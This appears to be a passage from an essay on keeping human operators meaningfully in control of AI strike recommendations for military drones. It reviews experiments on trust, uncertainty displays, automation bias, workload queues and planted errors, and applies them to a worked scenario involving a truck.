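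A display of uncertainty is meant to help the operator judge when to be suspicious. Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, asked 30 pharmacists to check pictures of filled pill bottles with an AI that was right 82% of the time. Half of them also saw a chart of 50 probabilities that the AI had calculated for its answer. The pharmacists with the chart trusted the AI more at the end, although the difference is statistically significant only if one assumes beforehand that the chart can't reduce trust.

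The chart made the pharmacists' trust depend more on the AI's performance, rising more when the AI approved a correct drug and falling more when it approved a wrong one. This is more encouraging than higher trust alone, since an operator can trust a bad machine. But the pharmacists learned the correct answer after every bottle, and drone crews seldom get that feedback. A chart of 50 probabilities is also a lot to read in twelve seconds. A short warning such as "not tested in snow" might take one or two seconds, though that is a guess.

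Disagreement between several models may be easier to understand than a probability. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AIs on questions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each AI was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with a small panel than with a single AI, but larger panels did not improve accuracy further. People relied too much on unanimous panels. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

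A drone's screen could similarly show that one of three models detects no gun. That might prompt the operator to look again when a figure of 92% would not. But the participants read each AI's reasons in turn, which an operator would have no time to do. And if all three models were trained on the same pictures, they may agree only because they make the same mistake.

In the test that most resembled using a real weapon, 81 Australian trainee officers operated a simulated remote-controlled gun (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). They watched clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. Objects had simple labels that were correct in some clips and incorrect in others, and some clips had no labels. The researchers warned the trainees that the labels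 could be wrong.

The labels made no significant difference to the trainees' decisions. The incorrect labels did no detectable harm, but the correct ones apparently didn't help either, even though many of the trainees' own judgements were poor. In the clearer version of one scene, the published coefficients imply that the trainees chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera. Correct labels should have prevented some of those mistaken shootings.

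Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led trainees to disregard the labels. Every group received the warning, so its effect is unknown. The labels also only named objects, and a recommendation to strike might have been harder to ignore. A general warning takes no time during an attack, but it doesn't show an operator which labels to doubt. A more specific warning, such as "often mistakes pipes for guns", would at least indicate what to check.

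### A real option to wait

Waiting was often the best choice in the earlier calculations, but operators have to be willing to choose it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered hard questions about visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

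In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time when they could ask it. In another experiment, the advice appeared unprompted, as a drone's recommendation does, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Where the researchers measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 when AI was available, although people gave fewer correct answers.

Financial incentives helped only a little. When a wrong answer cost ten cents and declining cost nothing, people who saw unrequested advice declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% for people without AI. Answering film trivia is very different from deciding on a strike, and an operator who fears killing a child may hesitate more than someone who fears losing ten cents. Still, the results suggest that just giving operators a "hold" button may not lead them to use it much.

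Designers could instead make the hold automatic. Each recommendation would include the time of the picture it was based on and expire after a period planners had chosen for that kind of place. The approve button would then stop working until the operator had looked again. This adds no delay if the operator decides promptly. Looking again takes perhaps three to seven seconds, judging by the studies of drivers described earlier.

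Letting a recommendation expire could backfire if the screen shows a countdown. In the alien experiment, adding timers raised acceptance of poor advice from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice first. It would be safer to let the recommendation fade without a clock and to make sure everyone knows that an expired recommendation means "hold".

An approval should also expire. In the opening timetable, about 40 seconds pass between the last picture the operator examined and the impact, including the commander's clearance and the missile's flight. If a bystander has the earlier 0.5% chance of arriving each second, there is an 18% chance that someone arrives in that time. If the operator looks again just before release, about 27 seconds remain and the chance falls to 13%. With a weapon that takes seven seconds to hit, it would be about 4%. These figures are calculated from the assumed 0.5%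 rate, and they also assume that the operator notices everyone who is visible, which is optimistic, as the child in the Kabul video shows.

### Fewer recommendations per operator

The early drone experiments are more informative about workload than about defaults. Mitchell and colleagues found that 63% to 72% of the time drones spent waiting for a human passed because the operator hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* found that such lapses reduced the number of drones one person could handle by 36%, even when the machine acted by itself unless the operator objected. A crew plan based on one operator supervising ten drones should therefore allow for only six.

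*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a newer study of pilots supervising civilian delivery drones, found by contrast that performance did not fall as the number of drones rose. This is compatible with the earlier findings if the delivery drones mostly flew themselves and seldom needed the pilot's judgement. An army should therefore limit the number of recommendations per operator, not just the number of aircraft.

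That limit has to leave some slack, because recommendations don't arrive evenly. Suppose a proper check takes two minutes. One operator could in theory complete 30 an hour, but if recommendations arrive at random, many will come while the operator is busy. The average wait before a check begins is

wait = u × s ÷ [2 × (1 − u)]

where s is the length of a check and u is the share of the operator's time that checks take up.

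| Recommendations per hour | Operator's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 20 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 9 minutes |

At 30 recommendations an hour, the queue keeps growing. Even at 15, the average wait is as long as the truck took to reach the village, so many urgent recommendations would expire before anyone saw them. The software could put urgent cases first. ARI argues that armed forces should set review time deliberately when they design the system. Limiting recommendations per hour adds no time to any one decision, but it requires more staff.

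### Training, planted errors and protection

Operators can also practise on the machine's known mistakes. Before a mission, a crew could spend an hour on recorded cases in which the software mistook pipes for guns or failed in snow. The crew would also need cases the software got right, because a crew that sees only failures may learn to refuse everything. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked this kind of practice, and training may be one reason the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did.

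Practice should include slow sessions as well as fast ones. In the smaller experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who had worked against a timer kept working in much the same way after the timer was gone. Operators who train only on emergencies might similarly rush even when they have an hour.

A related idea is to plant false recommendations among the real ones. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. If the software makes one mistake in 100 recommendations, adding five planted errors for every 100 real recommendations would mean the operator sees about six wrong ones in 105. The planted errors would also show how many the operator catches, but measuring that rate precisely would take many of them. An operator who catches 18 of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

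Planting errors at this rate adds about 5% to the workload, because operators must check each one. The weapon must be unable to fire on a planted target, and the planting should stop during an emergency. Operators might also start refusing real targets because they suspect a test, so supervisors would have to count those refusals as well.

Protecting operators from punishment is meant to remove a reason to approve strikes, since people may blame a pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching one. An army could promise not to penalise operators for a veto that was reasonable on the information available at the time, even if a truck they spared turns out to have carried rockets. Similarly, American civilian pilots who promptly report unintentional mistakes can avoid some penalties. The promise shouldn't cover an operator who refuses every recommendation without examining it.

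This protection takes no time during a strike, and it may save time if operators stop worrying about how a refusal will look. It probably isn't enough by itself, because people with AI advice in the film experiments rarely declined to answer, even though declining carried no penalty.

### The truck again

In the opening scene, the crew had 28 of the 60 seconds for its decision and the launch. The remedies fit into that time only if the commander has agreed beforehand on what would justify a strike.

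| Step | Original seconds | With the remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the box | 3 | 3 |
| Looking at the truck | 12 | 12, with the label hidden |
| Deciding | 10, including the commander's clearance | 5, under a rule agreed beforehand |
| Laser on, trigger | 3 | 3 |
| Fresh look at the road | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 28 |

The software now marks the pickup with a plain box. The operator sees something long on the truck bed and records "can't tell". The software then shows its label, "vehicle, hostile, 92%", with a close-up of the supposed gun and a note that it sometimes mistakes pipes for guns. The rule for this road forbids approval on the recommendation alone. No soldier has reported seeing a gun, so the operator does nothing, the recommendation expires and the truck drives into the village.

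If a soldier by the road had reported a gun in time, the operator could have approved the strike and used the last five seconds to check for bystanders. On a road as busy as the one in the earlier example, a 25-second flight would still be too long unless the crew could divert the missile. For a suspected car bomb, the commander would have set a lower threshold, and the operator might have had to act on weaker evidence.

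The default, the agreed rule and the limit on workload have the best support, partly because they take no time from the operator. Some evidence from puzzles and emergency medicine supports hiding the label, but the five seconds allowed for comparing the label with the operator's own judgement are a guess. The plain box is also a hint, since the operator knows the software marks only suspected targets. Designers could weaken the hint by boxing some ordinary vehicles too, though this would add work.

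None of the experiments described here tested this whole sequence or used serving drone crews on live missions. An army could test it using recordings of flights for which it later learned what was in each truck. Half the crews would use the old screen and half the new one, and the army would count how many harmless trucks each group struck, how many real targets it spared and how many seconds it took.
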